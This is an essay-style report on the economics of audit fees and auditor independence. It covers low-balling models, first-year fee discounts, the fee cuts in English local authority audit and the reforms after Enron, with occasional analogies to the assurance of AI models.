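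Dye argued in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement* (1991) that low-balling depends on secrecy about fees. If investors could see that an auditor would earn a surplus from keeping a client, they would trust its reports less, which would give the client a reason not to pay the surplus. Publishing fees should therefore remove both the surplus and the low first bid. But investors would have to work out what an audit ought to cost, which is difficult even for researchers with thousands of audits to compare.

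*A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence* presents a model in which low-balling and compromised independence can arise even without switching costs, because auditors differ in cost and quality and the parties have unequal information. The paper also tests the model in laboratory markets.

### What automation does to the auditor's stake

DeAngelo did not consider automation, but her equations are easy to extend to it. If software lowers the yearly cost of the audit from 100 to 60 and changes nothing else, the first bid and all later fees fall by 40. The stake stays at 45.5 because it depends on the start-up and switching costs, not on the yearly cost of the audit. It therefore rises from 43% of a year's fee to 70%.

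Automation may change the other costs too. If a new auditor's software can read the client's records on the first day, the start-up and switching costs fall and so does the stake. If the existing auditor has connected its own software to the client's systems, leaving may become harder. These invented figures show both possibilities:

| | Yearly cost | Start-up cost | Switching cost | First bid | Later fee | Stake |
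|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 30 | 20 | 84.5 | 104.5 | 45.5 |
| Cheaper audit | 60 | 30 | 20 | 44.5 | 64.5 | 45.5 |
| Cheaper audit, easier switching | 60 | 15 | 5 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 18.2 |
| Cheaper audit, harder switching | 60 | 30 | 40 | 26.4 | 66.4 | 63.6 |

An auditor with a larger stake in a client, relative to the fee, is not always more willing to hide a problem. In DeAngelo's account, the fear of losing its other clients restrains the auditor. Simunic and Stein describe the combined surpluses from those clients as a "collateral bond". Suppose an auditor will certainly lose a client if it reports a problem, and will lose every client if it is caught hiding one. With ten equally valuable clients, hiding the problem pays only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. With a hundred, the chance has to be below 1%. These thresholds don't depend on the size of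 each stake, so automating all the audits doesn't change them.

The ratio does matter if penalties depend on fees. Suppose an auditor caught hiding a problem pays a fine of twice its annual fee and suffers no other loss. Before automation, the fine is 209, and a 22% chance of being caught is enough to outweigh a stake of 45.5. After automation, the fine is 129, and the chance has to be 35%. A regulator that ties fines to fees would therefore need to catch a larger share of offenders to keep the same deterrent.

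Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to reality. Chu and colleagues knew of no earlier research that had directly measured start-up and switching costs, and they did not try to measure them either. They found that US clients paid more between 2000 and 2011 when fewer local audit firms were large enough to serve them, and took this as a sign that costly switching gives auditors pricing power. An AI developer might be in a similar position if only two or three evaluators can test its models, and would then find it hard to get a discount by threatening to leave.

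### Whether first-year discounts exist

Researchers can observe fees more easily than stakes, so they have mostly tested DeAngelo's model by looking for discounts after a change of auditor. *The Effects of Auditor Change on Audit Fees* (Simon and Francis, 1988) found that American companies paid about 24% less than normal in a new auditor's first year and about 15% less in each of the next two. Fees returned to normal in the fourth year, which fits the idea that auditors discount to win clients. The recovery was slower than in DeAngelo's model, where fees return to normal in the second year, probably because clients resist a sudden increase.

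Gregory and Collier (1996), in *Audit Fees And Auditor Change*, found the same pattern of fee cuts and recovery among British companies in 1991. This finding is hard to reconcile with Dye's theory, because British companies already had to publish their audit fees.

More recent American evidence casts doubt on first-year discounts. In *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019) examined 34 studies published between 2011 and 2018, 27 of which had found such discounts. They argue that these discounts come from a measurement error. Most companies that change auditors do so partway through the year, after the old auditor has reviewed some of the quarterly accounts. The SEC requires a company to disclose what it paid the new auditor but not what it paid the old one. If a year's work normally costs $1 million and the new auditor does three-quarters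 of it at the full rate, its $750,000 fee looks like a 25% discount.

Barua and colleagues studied 3,102 changes of auditor between 2004 and 2015, and in 62% of them the company disclosed only the new auditor's fee. They corrected for this in several ways. When they looked at the new auditor's first full year, the discount disappeared. When they used the date of each appointment to estimate what a full first year would have cost, the average company paid more than normal. Some companies may still have received discounts, but they found no link between these discounts and later restatements, missed warnings of failure or other signs of a poor audit.

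This does not explain away the discounts that Simon and Francis found. The SEC did not require auditors to review quarterly accounts until 2000, so the mistake probably mattered less in their data, and a part-year fee cannot explain a discount in the second or third year. First-year discounts may have been real in the 1980s and faded later. Dye's theory could explain the change, since American companies have had to disclose their audit fees since the SEC adopted its rule in 2000, but it does not explain the British discounts. Chan (1999) offers another explanation. If auditors specialise, each faces less competition for the clients that suit it best and has less reason to discount.

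Even if measured correctly, first-year discounts would be weak evidence about independence. In DeAngelo's model, the gap between the first fee and later ones equals the client's switching cost, which is 20 in the example above. If switching cost the client nothing, every fee would be 102.7 and no discount would be visible, but the auditor would still have a stake of 27.3 because a rival would have to pay the start-up cost. A visible discount also need not involve a loss. *What does an audit really cost?* separates an audit's fixed costs from its variable ones and explains that a firm with idle staff in a quiet month can offer a lower fee and still gain from the work.

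There is also little evidence that audits suffer when a new auditor discounts its fee. Barua and colleagues cite one study from China in which discounted audits were more likely to lead to sanctions and manipulated earnings, but only when the partner signing the accounts had also changed. A partner who follows a client to a new firm already knows the business, and that may matter more to the audit than the lower fee.

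### Fee cuts in the 2008 recession

A company that wants a cheaper audit can ask its current auditor for a discount, as KPMG did in 2025, rather than switch to another. The recession of 2007 to 2009 led many American companies to ask for discounts at the same time, even though no new technology had made their audits cheaper. Compliance Week reported that almost half of the nearly 2,000 companies in one study won lower audit fees in 2008.

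Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li published that study in 2014 as *Fee pressure and audit quality*. They measured fee pressure as the estimated normal fee for a company minus the fee it actually paid. If the normal fee was $1 million and a company paid $850,000, its auditor was under $150,000 of fee pressure. Companies whose auditors were under more fee pressure in 2008 were significantly more likely to have misstatements in their audited accounts. Compliance Week's account of the early version suggests that the problem was greatest at smaller audit firms.

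This is some of the most direct evidence that a cheaper audit can be a worse one, but companies in trouble want to save money on their audits and also have more reason to publish misleading accounts. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, half are struggling. Misstatements occur at 10% of the struggling companies and 5% of the healthy ones, whatever they pay their auditors. If 400 struggling companies and 100 healthy ones get a fee cut, 45 of those 500 companies (9%) will have misstatements, compared with 30 (6%) of the 500 that don't get a cut. Fee cuts would seem to raise the risk by half even though they had no effect.

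Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies with similar debts, profits and growth, but they cannot rule it out, because managers know things about their companies' prospects that do not appear in the accounts. Chen, Krishnan and Yu (2018), in *The relation between audit fee cuts during the global financial crisis*, considered the recession a good opportunity to study auditors because it was an outside shock that put fees under pressure everywhere. But it also hit the clients, some much harder than others.

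A low fee is also an imperfect measure of fee pressure, since it can reflect tidy accounts or an efficient auditor as well as hard bargaining. Efficiency probably mattered little in 2008, but a researcher who used the same method on audits in 2026 could mistake the effect of good software for fee pressure.

Krishnan and Zhang (2014), in *Is there a relation between audit fee cuts during the global financial crisis and banks' financial reporting quality?*, avoided some of these problems by studying a single industry. They examined loan-loss provisions, the amounts that banks set aside for loans they expect customers not to repay. A bank can make its profits look better by setting aside too little, but researchers can compare its estimate with the loans that later go bad. Banks that cut their audit fees did not generally report less reliably, contrary to what Ettredge and colleagues' results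 would suggest. One possible reason is that government supervisors were also watching banks' bad loans closely in those years, which may have limited the harm from reduced audit work.

*How Do Audit Firms Respond to Fee Pressure?*, co-written by Erik Beardsley of the University of Notre Dame, found that offices under pressure on audit fees moved towards selling other services. According to Compliance Week, it covered 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013. Fee pressure was associated with more misstatements, as in 2008. So was growth in other services, but only at offices under fee pressure. The shift towards other services was clearer at small and medium-sized offices and outside the Big Four. Perhaps their best people moved from audits to better-paid work. An AI assessor that sells cheap certificates alongside expensive consulting could also be tempted to favour the consulting.

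Higher fees do not reliably buy better audits. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) found that firms with generally higher fees did better audits, but it found no sign that individual clients who paid more than expected got better ones. Low fees might still affect quality more than high ones, since an auditor can keep an extra $100,000 as profit but may have to cut work if it loses the same amount.

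Fewer hours can also go with better work. Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?* describes a study of the American Big Four that used private data comparing what auditors collected with their standard rates. Where unusually high profits lasted for several years, which the researchers took as a sign of weak competition, auditors worked fewer hours and their audits were better. The researchers were cautious about cause and effect. Experienced auditors who know a client well could be faster, better and more profitable at once. Profits stayed high on these shorter audits, unlike audits where the auditor cuts hours after conceding a discount.

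The size of the discount depended partly on who was negotiating. *Who's Really in Charge?* (Beck and Mauldin, 2014) compared the influence of finance chiefs at American companies during the crisis with that of audit committees, the directors legally responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. Fees fell more where the finance chief was more powerful and less where the audit committee was. This would make sense if finance chiefs care more about price and directors care more about protecting themselves from a bad audit. The result also means that, despite the law, executives still had some influence over the fees of the auditors checking their accounts.

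## The fee cuts in English local authority audit

In England, a single buyer sets the fees for almost every council, police and fire audit, whereas American companies negotiated individually for cheaper audits in 2008. After a series of deep fee cuts, the English auditors began to miss their deadlines in large numbers. Few of these bodies chose their own auditor, so the case shows what low fees can do even when an auditor has little reason to fear dismissal by the client.

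### From the Audit Commission to a central buyer

Until 2015 a public body, the Audit Commission, appointed the auditors of English councils and wrote the code they followed. The Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014 abolished the Commission and split its work among several organisations. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company owned by the Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, took over appointing auditors and setting fees. Councils could stay out of PSAA's scheme and hire their own auditor, but 484 of the 494 eligible bodies joined. Most joined to save time and effort, according to Cardiff Business School's *Review of lessons learned by Public Sector Audit Appointments Limited*, an evaluation that PSAA commissioned. Only seven objected to the auditor PSAA gave them, and PSAA accepted five of the objections.

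Each body pays a scale fee, a standard yearly price based largely on what it paid before. The Audit Commission cut scale fees by about 40% for 2012/13 and by another 25% for 2015/16. PSAA then cut them by 23% for 2018/19. A council that paid £100,000 before the first cut would have paid about £35,000 after the third. Some of the early savings were harmless, because the Commission had given up other activities that the fees used to fund. The 23% cut is harder to explain this way, because it came from firms bidding less for a growing amount of work.

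The fee cuts saved the audited bodies little relative to their spending. PSAA's largest contract covered 40% of the work and was worth £14.6 million a year, which implies a national total of about £36.5 million. On that basis, the last cut saved roughly £11 million a year, while the audited bodies together spent about £100 billion.

### How the tenders weighed price

When the Audit Commission bought audits from private firms, price counted for 60% of a bid's score and quality for 40%. PSAA's board knew that councils and others cared about quality, so in 2017 it gave the two equal weight. An invented example shows how much the weighting can matter. A careful firm bids £100,000 and scores 80 out of 100 for quality, while a cheaper firm bids £80,000 and scores 65. The lowest bid gets 100 for price, and the other gets 80 because it is a quarter higher.

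| Weight on price | Careful firm's score | Cheaper firm's score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 86 |
| 50% | 80 | 82.5 |
| 20% | 80 | 72 |

The cheaper firm wins whenever price counts for more than about 43% of the score. But a low weight on price helps only if the buyer can tell good bidders from bad ones. If the two firms had scored 75 and 70 for quality, they would have tied even with a 20% weight on price. PSAA judged quality from what firms wrote about their methods, and a firm that plans to skimp on the work can still write a good proposal.

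The weighting was probably not the only reason for the low bids. Eighty NHS trusts had to find their own auditors at about the same time, and their fees fell by an average of 19%. Councils outside the scheme got reductions similar to PSAA's. These buyers may also have weighed price heavily, but central purchasing wasn't necessary for a large discount.

The scheme looked like a success at first. Cardiff Business School called it "an outstanding example" of improvement led by councils. Of the 116 council finance chiefs who answered its 2018 survey, 79% were pleased with the lower fees but 46% worried that fees might be too low for a good service, so at least a quarter held both views. The larger audit firms warned that lower fees, tougher regulation and councils' financial troubles were making the work less attractive, but they still intended to keep doing it.

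### Late opinions, then no opinions

The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, tracked what happened next. These figures from the NAO's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021) show how many bodies published audited accounts by the deadline:

| Accounts for | Deadline | On time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 30 September 2015 | 97% |
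| 2015/16 | 30 September 2016 | 97% |
| 2016/17 | 30 September 2017 | 95% |
| 2017/18 | 31 July 2018 | 87% |
| 2018/19 | 31 July 2019 | 57% |
| 2019/20 | 30 November 2020 | 45% |

The earlier deadline probably explains the first drop, and the pandemic contributed to the last. Neither explains the fall from 87% to 57%, which came in the first year of the cheaper contracts.

Audit firms told the NAO they were short of qualified people. Some staff had moved to other work at the same firm and others had left auditing. They found local audit stressful and poorly paid, and thought few people valued it. Their replacements sometimes had to repeat work, and council finance staff had to explain things again. Delays also spread from one year to the next, because a team still working on last year's accounts can't start on this year's.

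The backlog peaked at 918 overdue opinions in September 2023, about two years' work for the whole system. Only 1% of local bodies had published audited accounts for 2022/23 on time (Eichler, 2026, *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*). The housing and local government ministry had treated a late opinion as a sign that something might be wrong at a council, but it could no longer do so when most opinions were late.

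The UK government concluded that auditors could not clear the backlog by finishing the audits. As part of measures it called "necessary but uncomfortable", it set statutory cut-off dates: 13 December 2024 for all accounts up to 2022/23, 28 February 2025 for 2023/24, and further dates for later years. Auditors who had not gathered enough evidence by the relevant date had to issue a disclaimed opinion, which states that they could not say whether the accounts were right.

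The cut-offs formally cleared the backlog. By the end of September 2025, auditors had delivered 435 of 460 opinions for 2023/24, according to PSAA's *October 2025 update* (2025). But that count includes disclaimed opinions, so it does not show how many accounts auditors had properly checked. Disclaimers also tend to recur for several years, because an auditor who doesn't know whether last year's closing balances were right can't rely on them as this year's opening balances.

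In June 2026 the NAO disclaimed the accounts for the whole UK public sector for the third year running because it lacked assurance about English councils (Public Finance, *NAO disclaims Whole of Government Accounts opinion again because of local audit*, 2026). Only 5% of English local authorities had submitted audited accounts on time for 2024/25 (Civil Service World, *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year*, 2026).

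### The price of getting auditors back

In 2016 PSAA sought "the most competitive prices" for audits, but its *Procurement Strategy 2022* (2022) aimed for the required quality at "a realistic market price". Price now counted for only 20% of a bid's score. The 80 marks for quality included 20 for resourcing and capacity and 25 for quality assurance and capability, according to PSAA's *Procurement outcome 2022*. Firms could also name the areas they were least able to cover and receive 30% more for working there.

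Even so, PSAA described the procurement as "challenging and protracted". It awarded contracts to six firms, the same number as in 2017, but BDO and Deloitte were no longer among them. KPMG, which had only one local audit client in 2019/20, returned, and two smaller firms, Bishop Fleming and Azets, won small contracts. The Azets contract was worth about £175,000 a year.

PSAA told councils to expect fees to rise by about 150%. The council whose fee had fallen from £100,000 to £35,000 would now pay about £87,000, still less than it had paid more than a decade earlier, even before adjusting for inflation. PSAA's *What audit fees apply under the audit contracts from April 2023?* attributes the increase mainly to greater audit requirements and a less competitive market. If low fees had driven firms away, the earlier cuts contributed to the later increase. The government had already promised councils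 £15 million to help with higher fees in 2021/22, more than the 23% cut had saved in a year, though part of the money was for publishing clearer information about services.

PSAA has extended the contracts to 2030, but a new public body, the Local Audit Office, will take over the appointment and oversight of auditors in stages until April 2027. The office launched at the end of 2026, and ministers can now ask it to examine authorities whose accounts are persistently late or inadequate. Bill Butler, who chairs both PSAA and the new office, told MPs in June 2026 that local audit was out of "intensive care" but still in "high dependency", according to *Survey reveals audit still struggling* (Lepper, 2026).

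MHCLG is still working on the supply of auditors. Its *Overhauling the local audit system*, published on 30 November 2026, includes plans for a more sustainable audit market and simpler reporting requirements. The ministry also asks in it what to do with any surplus PSAA holds.

### How much of the damage came from fees

None of these inquiries quantified how much of the damage low fees caused. Sir Tony Redmond came closest to blaming low fees in *Local authority financial reporting and external audit*, his 2020 review for the government. By the NAO's summary, he was concerned about the balance of price and quality in the contracts and concluded that the fee structure did not let auditors do their job "in an entirely satisfactory way". The NAO itself listed falling fees alongside growing audit demands and the declining appeal of the work. At a UK Parliament hearing with audit firms, MPs said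 their concern about whether councils could pay "the right fees to get the right people" predated the pandemic. The LGA, which owned the company that set the fees, says there is "no easy explanation".

Fees probably don't explain everything. Auditors had absorbed two large fee cuts by 2016 and still delivered 97% of that year's opinions on time. The old fees may have been generous, or the firms may have been relying on experienced staff whom they could not replace at the new fees.

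The accounts had also become harder to audit. International accounting standards required more work on property and pension valuations, and some councils had made complicated commercial investments. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the audit regulator, the FRC, expected auditors to do more. The FRC's first full round of local audit inspections under the new system covered the 2018/19 accounts, which were also the first affected by the 23% fee cut. The timing of the delays therefore can't show whether lower fees or tougher inspection did more harm.

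Weak council finance teams also caused delays. Between 2018/19 and 2019/20, the share of opinions delivered on time fell at every type of council but stayed about the same at police and fire bodies. PSAA had cut fees by the same percentage for all the bodies in its scheme, so the difference must have come from something other than the fee cuts, such as simpler accounts or less disruption from the pandemic. All five main audit firms did badly in 2019/20, so no single firm was responsible. Grant Thornton delivered 54% of its opinions on time and EY only 37%.

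The fees may still be partly to blame, because extra work does more damage when the price is fixed. If the fee falls by 23% and the audit then needs 20% more hours, the auditor earns 36% less per hour. PSAA could approve extra payments when an audit needed much more work than planned, but several firms told Cardiff Business School that this process was unnecessarily slow. With a higher or more flexible fee, the same new standards might have led firms to hire more staff.

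Scotland and Wales kept public bodies in charge of local audit. The Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield, which studied more than 300 English councils from 2018 to 2024, found that English audits performed notably worse than those in either country. This suggests that the English system contributed to the problem, but fees are not the only difference between the countries. The Lab recommends that the Local Audit Office build up enough of its own staff to offer a public alternative to private firms.

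### Why the auditors were late rather than lenient

Some local audits became thinner, or at least more of them failed inspection. The FRC judged only 40% of the local audits it inspected in 2019/20 to be good or in need of limited improvement, down from 64% the year before. But it inspected only 15 audits and chose more risky ones than usual. The accountancy institute that checked smaller local audits was satisfied with 11 of the 12 it reviewed.

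There is much less evidence that auditors hid what they found. Redmond did not question whether they did their audits professionally. Between August 2020 and January 2021, auditors issued public interest reports, the most serious kind of warning, about Nottingham, Croydon and Northampton councils. When they ran short of staff, they mostly delayed their opinions instead of signing off accounts they had not finished checking.

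Auditors' incentives help to explain the delays. An auditor who signed too early could fail an FRC inspection, but missing the deadline had no major consequences for the firm. PSAA did not believe it had the power to require an opinion by a particular date. The American auditors who admitted to false sign-offs in 1976 had been under pressure from deadlines as well as budgets. A company with an AI product to release is unlikely to wait two years for its assessor, so low fees in AI assurance may lead to less thorough testing rather than the late opinions they led to in England.

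The main harm in England was that auditors left the market. Counting the firms would have missed much of this, because PSAA awarded six contracts in 2017 and six in 2022, while experienced people left the firms that stayed. A market with few suppliers is also vulnerable to losing any one of them. In 2019/20, Grant Thornton and EY did 71% of the audits. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, so losing one or two could matter even more.

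Central appointment protected auditors in one respect, because a council that disliked its auditor's findings could not hire another firm. But it did not ensure that the fee covered the work. PSAA also belonged to the councils' own association, so it shared their interest in a low price. An independent buyer that weighs price heavily can remove the auditor's fear of dismissal and still leave too few auditors to do the job. Any scheme that assigns assessors to AI companies would also need to set an adequate fee. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had combined random assignment with a fixed fee before PSAA awarded its first contracts.

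## The rules on auditor independence written after Enron

Most English councils did not choose their auditors and paid them little. Enron, the Houston energy company, chose Arthur Andersen and paid it $25 million for the 2000 audit and another $27 million that year for consulting and other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the European Union rewrote its own audit rules in 2014, after the financial crisis. Both legislatures tried to make auditors more independent while still having clients pay them.

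### What went wrong at Enron

Enron wanted to keep losses on some of its investments out of its reported profits. In 2000 it began setting up four entities, called the Raptors, that promised to cover those losses. LJM2, a partnership run by Enron's finance chief, put $30 million into each Raptor so that the entity would count as independent, and got about $40 million back from each within six months. That left the Raptors with little except Enron shares and promises of more, so Enron was insuring itself.

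Andersen agreed to the accounting, according to a July 2002 report by a U.S. Senate subcommittee, and the Raptors hid almost $1 billion of losses in a year. Andersen changed its mind in September 2001. The next month, Enron recorded a $710 million charge and cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, and investors sold its shares.

Andersen had known for some time that Enron was a risky client. At a meeting in February 2001, its accountants discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief. They decided to keep Enron, estimating that its fees could reach $100 million a year and judging that they could manage the risks, according to documents that congressional investigators obtained (Fox News, 2015).

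In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen failed mainly at reporting problems, since its staff had seen the deals that later brought Enron down. It is harder to show that the fees were the reason. The Congressional Research Service (2002) left open whether consulting work had compromised Andersen, and some Andersen accountants may have sincerely believed the accounting was acceptable. Demetrios Logothetis, who now chairs the US audit regulator, also blames the firm's structure. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he describes partners with strong financial incentives and local offices that head office struggled to control. By this account, someone at Andersen who knew the right answer could still be overruled.

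### How a cheap audit can sell consulting

Selling both audits and consulting gave audit firms a reason to offer cheap audits to other clients, although Enron's own audit was not cheap. Suppose an audit costs 100 to carry out, and the auditor expects to make a profit of 18 by selling consulting to the same client. The auditor can bid 85 for the audit, lose 15 on it, and still come out 3 ahead. A rival that sells only audits cannot match that price without losing money.

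Consulting work also gives the client a quieter way to punish its auditor. Dismissing an auditor attracts attention, because a listed American company has to announce it and disclose certain disagreements. If the client gives its next consulting project to another firm, nobody outside will notice.

A ban on consulting removes the profit of 18, so the client can no longer threaten to withdraw it. A bid of 85 then loses money unless the auditor expects to raise the audit fee later. An independence rule can therefore discourage some very low bids without regulating audit fees.

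### The main rules

The EU rules below apply to "public-interest entities", chiefly listed companies, banks and insurers. The US rules apply to companies that file accounts with the SEC, though some apply only to listed companies.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | A committee of independent directors | Shareholders, usually from at least two candidates recommended by the audit committee |
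| Consulting for audit clients | Ban on most kinds; audit committee must approve the rest | Ban on a longer list, and a cap on fees for the rest at 70% of average audit fees over three years |
| Lead partner's maximum term | 5 years | 7 years |
| Audit firm's maximum term | None | 10 years, or up to 20 with a new tender and 24 with joint auditors, if the country allows it |
| Publication of fees | Required, by type of service | Required, by type of service |
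| Fees that depend on the audit's result | Banned | Banned |
| Dependence on one client | No fixed limit | Review if one client provides over 15% of the firm's income for three years running |
| Wait before an auditor takes a senior job at the client | 1 year | 2 years for leading partners |

None of these rules sets a minimum fee. The international ethics code for accountants states that a fee can be so low that good work becomes difficult, but it gives no figure and does not treat undercutting a rival as unethical in itself. EU law requires auditors to give each audit enough time and staff without saying how much is enough. South Korea comes closer to a minimum, because its accountancy institute began publishing standard hours for audits in 2019, though these specify effort and leave the price to negotiation.

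If KPMG International had been a listed company, the 14% discount Grant Thornton gave it would not by itself have broken any of the rules in the table. The rules would have made Grant Thornton less dependent on KPMG's goodwill, but no one could have used them to tell whether Grant Thornton was still doing enough work.

### Consulting bans, audit committees and published fees

The evidence for the American ban on consulting by auditors is weaker than the ban's popularity suggests. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that restated accounts from 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. If consulting corrupts auditors, the companies that restated should have bought more of it from their auditors. The study found no consistent link between restatements and the design of financial computer systems or internal audit work, both of which Congress had just banned. Restatements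 were more common among companies that paid their auditors for other, unspecified services. They were less common among companies that bought tax advice from their auditors, possibly because an auditor who also handles a client's taxes understands the client better.

That study cannot settle the matter because restatements are too imperfect a measure. The ban may also do more good when audit fees are under pressure. In their earlier study of American audit offices, Beardsley and his co-authors linked growth in non-audit services to misstatements only where audit fees were already under pressure.

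As a side effect, the EU's 70% cap discourages auditors from cutting audit fees to win consulting work. If Enron's audit fees had averaged $25 million, the cap would have limited Andersen's other permitted work to $17.5 million. If Andersen had then cut its annual audit fee by $1 million to please Enron, it would eventually have lost up to $700,000 a year of permitted consulting as well. The cap has no such effect on an auditor that sells no consulting to its client.

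Audit committees are supposed to hire the auditor on behalf of shareholders, so that the executives who prepared the accounts cannot choose a lenient one. The rule took only some of the power away from executives, since powerful finance chiefs still won larger fee cuts in the 2008 recession. Committees also have to ask for some of the information they need. One speaker at an event covered in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem* complained that he had to request his auditor's inspection reports, and proposed requiring firms to provide them every year.

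Fee disclosure, discussed earlier with Dye's model, did not prevent Enron's collapse. The SEC adopted its disclosure rule in 2000, and in the spring of 2001 Enron published its payments to Andersen, which showed that the auditor earned more from other work than from the audit. Disclosure is still useful because it lets researchers and investors compare fees, though not the work behind them.

### Changing the partner or the firm

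After several years, an audit partner has usually approved a client's difficult accounting choices more than once, and so has more to defend than a new partner. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) tested this in China, where they could see the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Researchers elsewhere seldom have this data. Auditors required more corrections in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. Departing partners perhaps wanted to leave their files in order because they expected a colleague to read them. Because the study counts errors that auditors both found and made companies correct, it comes closer to DeAngelo's definition of quality than a study of restatements can.

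Firm rotation goes further by limiting how long an auditor can earn a surplus from a client. In the earlier example, an auditor earned a surplus of about 4.5 a year, and keeping the client forever was worth 45.5. If the yearly surplus stays the same but the law ends the engagement after ten years, keeping the client is worth about 26 after the first year and about 4 after the ninth, so the auditor has less and less to lose by annoying the client.

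Each new audit firm also has to learn the client's business. Cameran and colleagues (2015) studied Italy, which has required rotation after nine years since 1975. In the first year, new auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal and charged about 16% less. Fees later rose above normal, and the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years than afterwards. Rotation therefore did not end low-balling, and may have created more occasions for it.

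Spain made audit firm rotation mandatory in the early 1990s but repealed the requirement before more than a few firms had to leave. Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009) found that auditors of struggling Spanish companies were no more likely to issue going-concern warnings while the requirement was in force. The early repeal makes this a weak test, but the Italian and Spanish results together give little reason to think that firm rotation improves audits enough to justify its costs.

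American policymakers reached a similar view. Sarbanes-Oxley required the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, to study firm rotation. Nearly all the largest audit firms told the office that a first-year audit would cost over 20% more than later ones. The firms had an obvious interest in opposing rotation, but the Italian hours suggest their estimate was not absurd. The audit regulator raised rotation again in 2011. The House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid it, and the regulator dropped the idea.

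### The 15% thresholds

An auditor that gets a large share of its income from one client may be unable to afford to lose that client. Under EU law, an auditor that earns more than 15% of its income from one public-interest client for three years in a row must tell the client's audit committee. The committee then considers whether another auditor should review the work. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for at most two more years.

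The international ethics code, which many countries adopt, uses the same percentage but requires action sooner. After two years above 15%, the firm has to consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it signs. After five years, it has to resign unless there is a compelling public interest in its staying.

Neither threshold would have flagged Andersen's dependence on Enron. The firm's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so Enron's $52 million was roughly 0.6% of it, and even the $100 million Andersen hoped for would have been little more than 1%. But Enron mattered enormously to the Houston office and to the partner who ran the audit. A threshold based on the whole firm's income doesn't measure how much the people who make the decisions depend on a client.

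Small firms have trouble keeping each client's share of their fees below 15%. A firm with five equal clients earns 20% from each, and it needs at least seven to get under the limit. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models could fail this test however honest they were, because so few companies build such models. Charging one client less reduces that client's share, even if it leads to less testing.

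### Contingent fees, jobs at clients and lawsuits

The rules ban contingent fees, which depend on the audit's result, such as a bonus for a clean opinion. Because compliant auditors don't charge these fees, researchers have few audits with them to compare against audits without them. The ban doesn't cover the client's decision whether to rehire the auditor the next year. An auditor who expects a clean opinion to secure another five years of fees has a similar incentive to give one, though the money comes later.

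Cooling-off periods address another kind of reward, the prospect of a job at the client. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen, and an auditor who hopes to make a similar move may not want to offend the client. Former auditors also know how their old colleagues test the accounts. Menon and Williams (2004) found more signs of managed earnings at companies whose officers or directors had been partners in their audit firm. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found no such pattern at companies that hired executives from their auditor. A one-year wait is a small burden, so mixed evidence may be enough to justify the rule, but it is also a short time for someone expecting a well-paid job.

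The threat of lawsuits can deter auditors from careless work even if nobody notices that their fee was low. When an American company first sells shares to the public, investors who sue over false accounts do not have to prove that the auditor meant to deceive them, and the auditor has to show that it was careful. Investors who sue over later annual accounts have a harder case to prove. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) compared audits under the two regimes and found that accounts were more cautious and auditors charged more under the stricter one. Companies about to sell shares differ in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that liability makes auditors do more work and charge more for it.

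Liability can also be severe enough to harm the market. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, after its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm soon stopped auditing public companies. This reduced the number of very large audit firms from five to four. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

### Inspection by an outside body

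Before 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review a few weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. For auditors of public companies, Sarbanes-Oxley replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes auditors.

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the staff. The most serious findings concern audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion when it signed. The PCAOB publishes these findings but keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

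Audit firms do not choose their inspector, the PCAOB, or negotiate its price. A levy on public companies and brokers pays for most of its work. For 2026, the levy was $280.3 million for companies and $25.7 million for brokers, according to Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. The companies' share is only about 1.5% of the $18.7 billion they paid in audit fees for fiscal 2025.

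Inspections deter auditors from skipping tests only if the expected loss from being caught exceeds the saving. Suppose an auditor can save 10 by skipping tests, and inspectors check one audit in 20. If inspectors always notice the missing tests, being caught has to cost the auditor more than 200. If they notice only half the time, it has to cost more than 400. Automation may change the saving and the chance of detection, but a regulator still needs enough inspectors and large enough penalties.

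The evidence for inspection is better than for most of the other safeguards. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of companies registered with the SEC, but some foreign governments refused to let it in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that were open to inspection with those that were not. The two groups showed no observable difference in quality before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses (serious flaws in a client's internal checks), and their clients showed fewer signs of managed earnings. The effect appeared whether or not the country had an audit regulator of its own.

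Governments did not decide at random whether to admit the PCAOB, so something else in those countries could have changed at the same time. Still, the two groups were similar beforehand, which makes this evidence more convincing than a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected firms.

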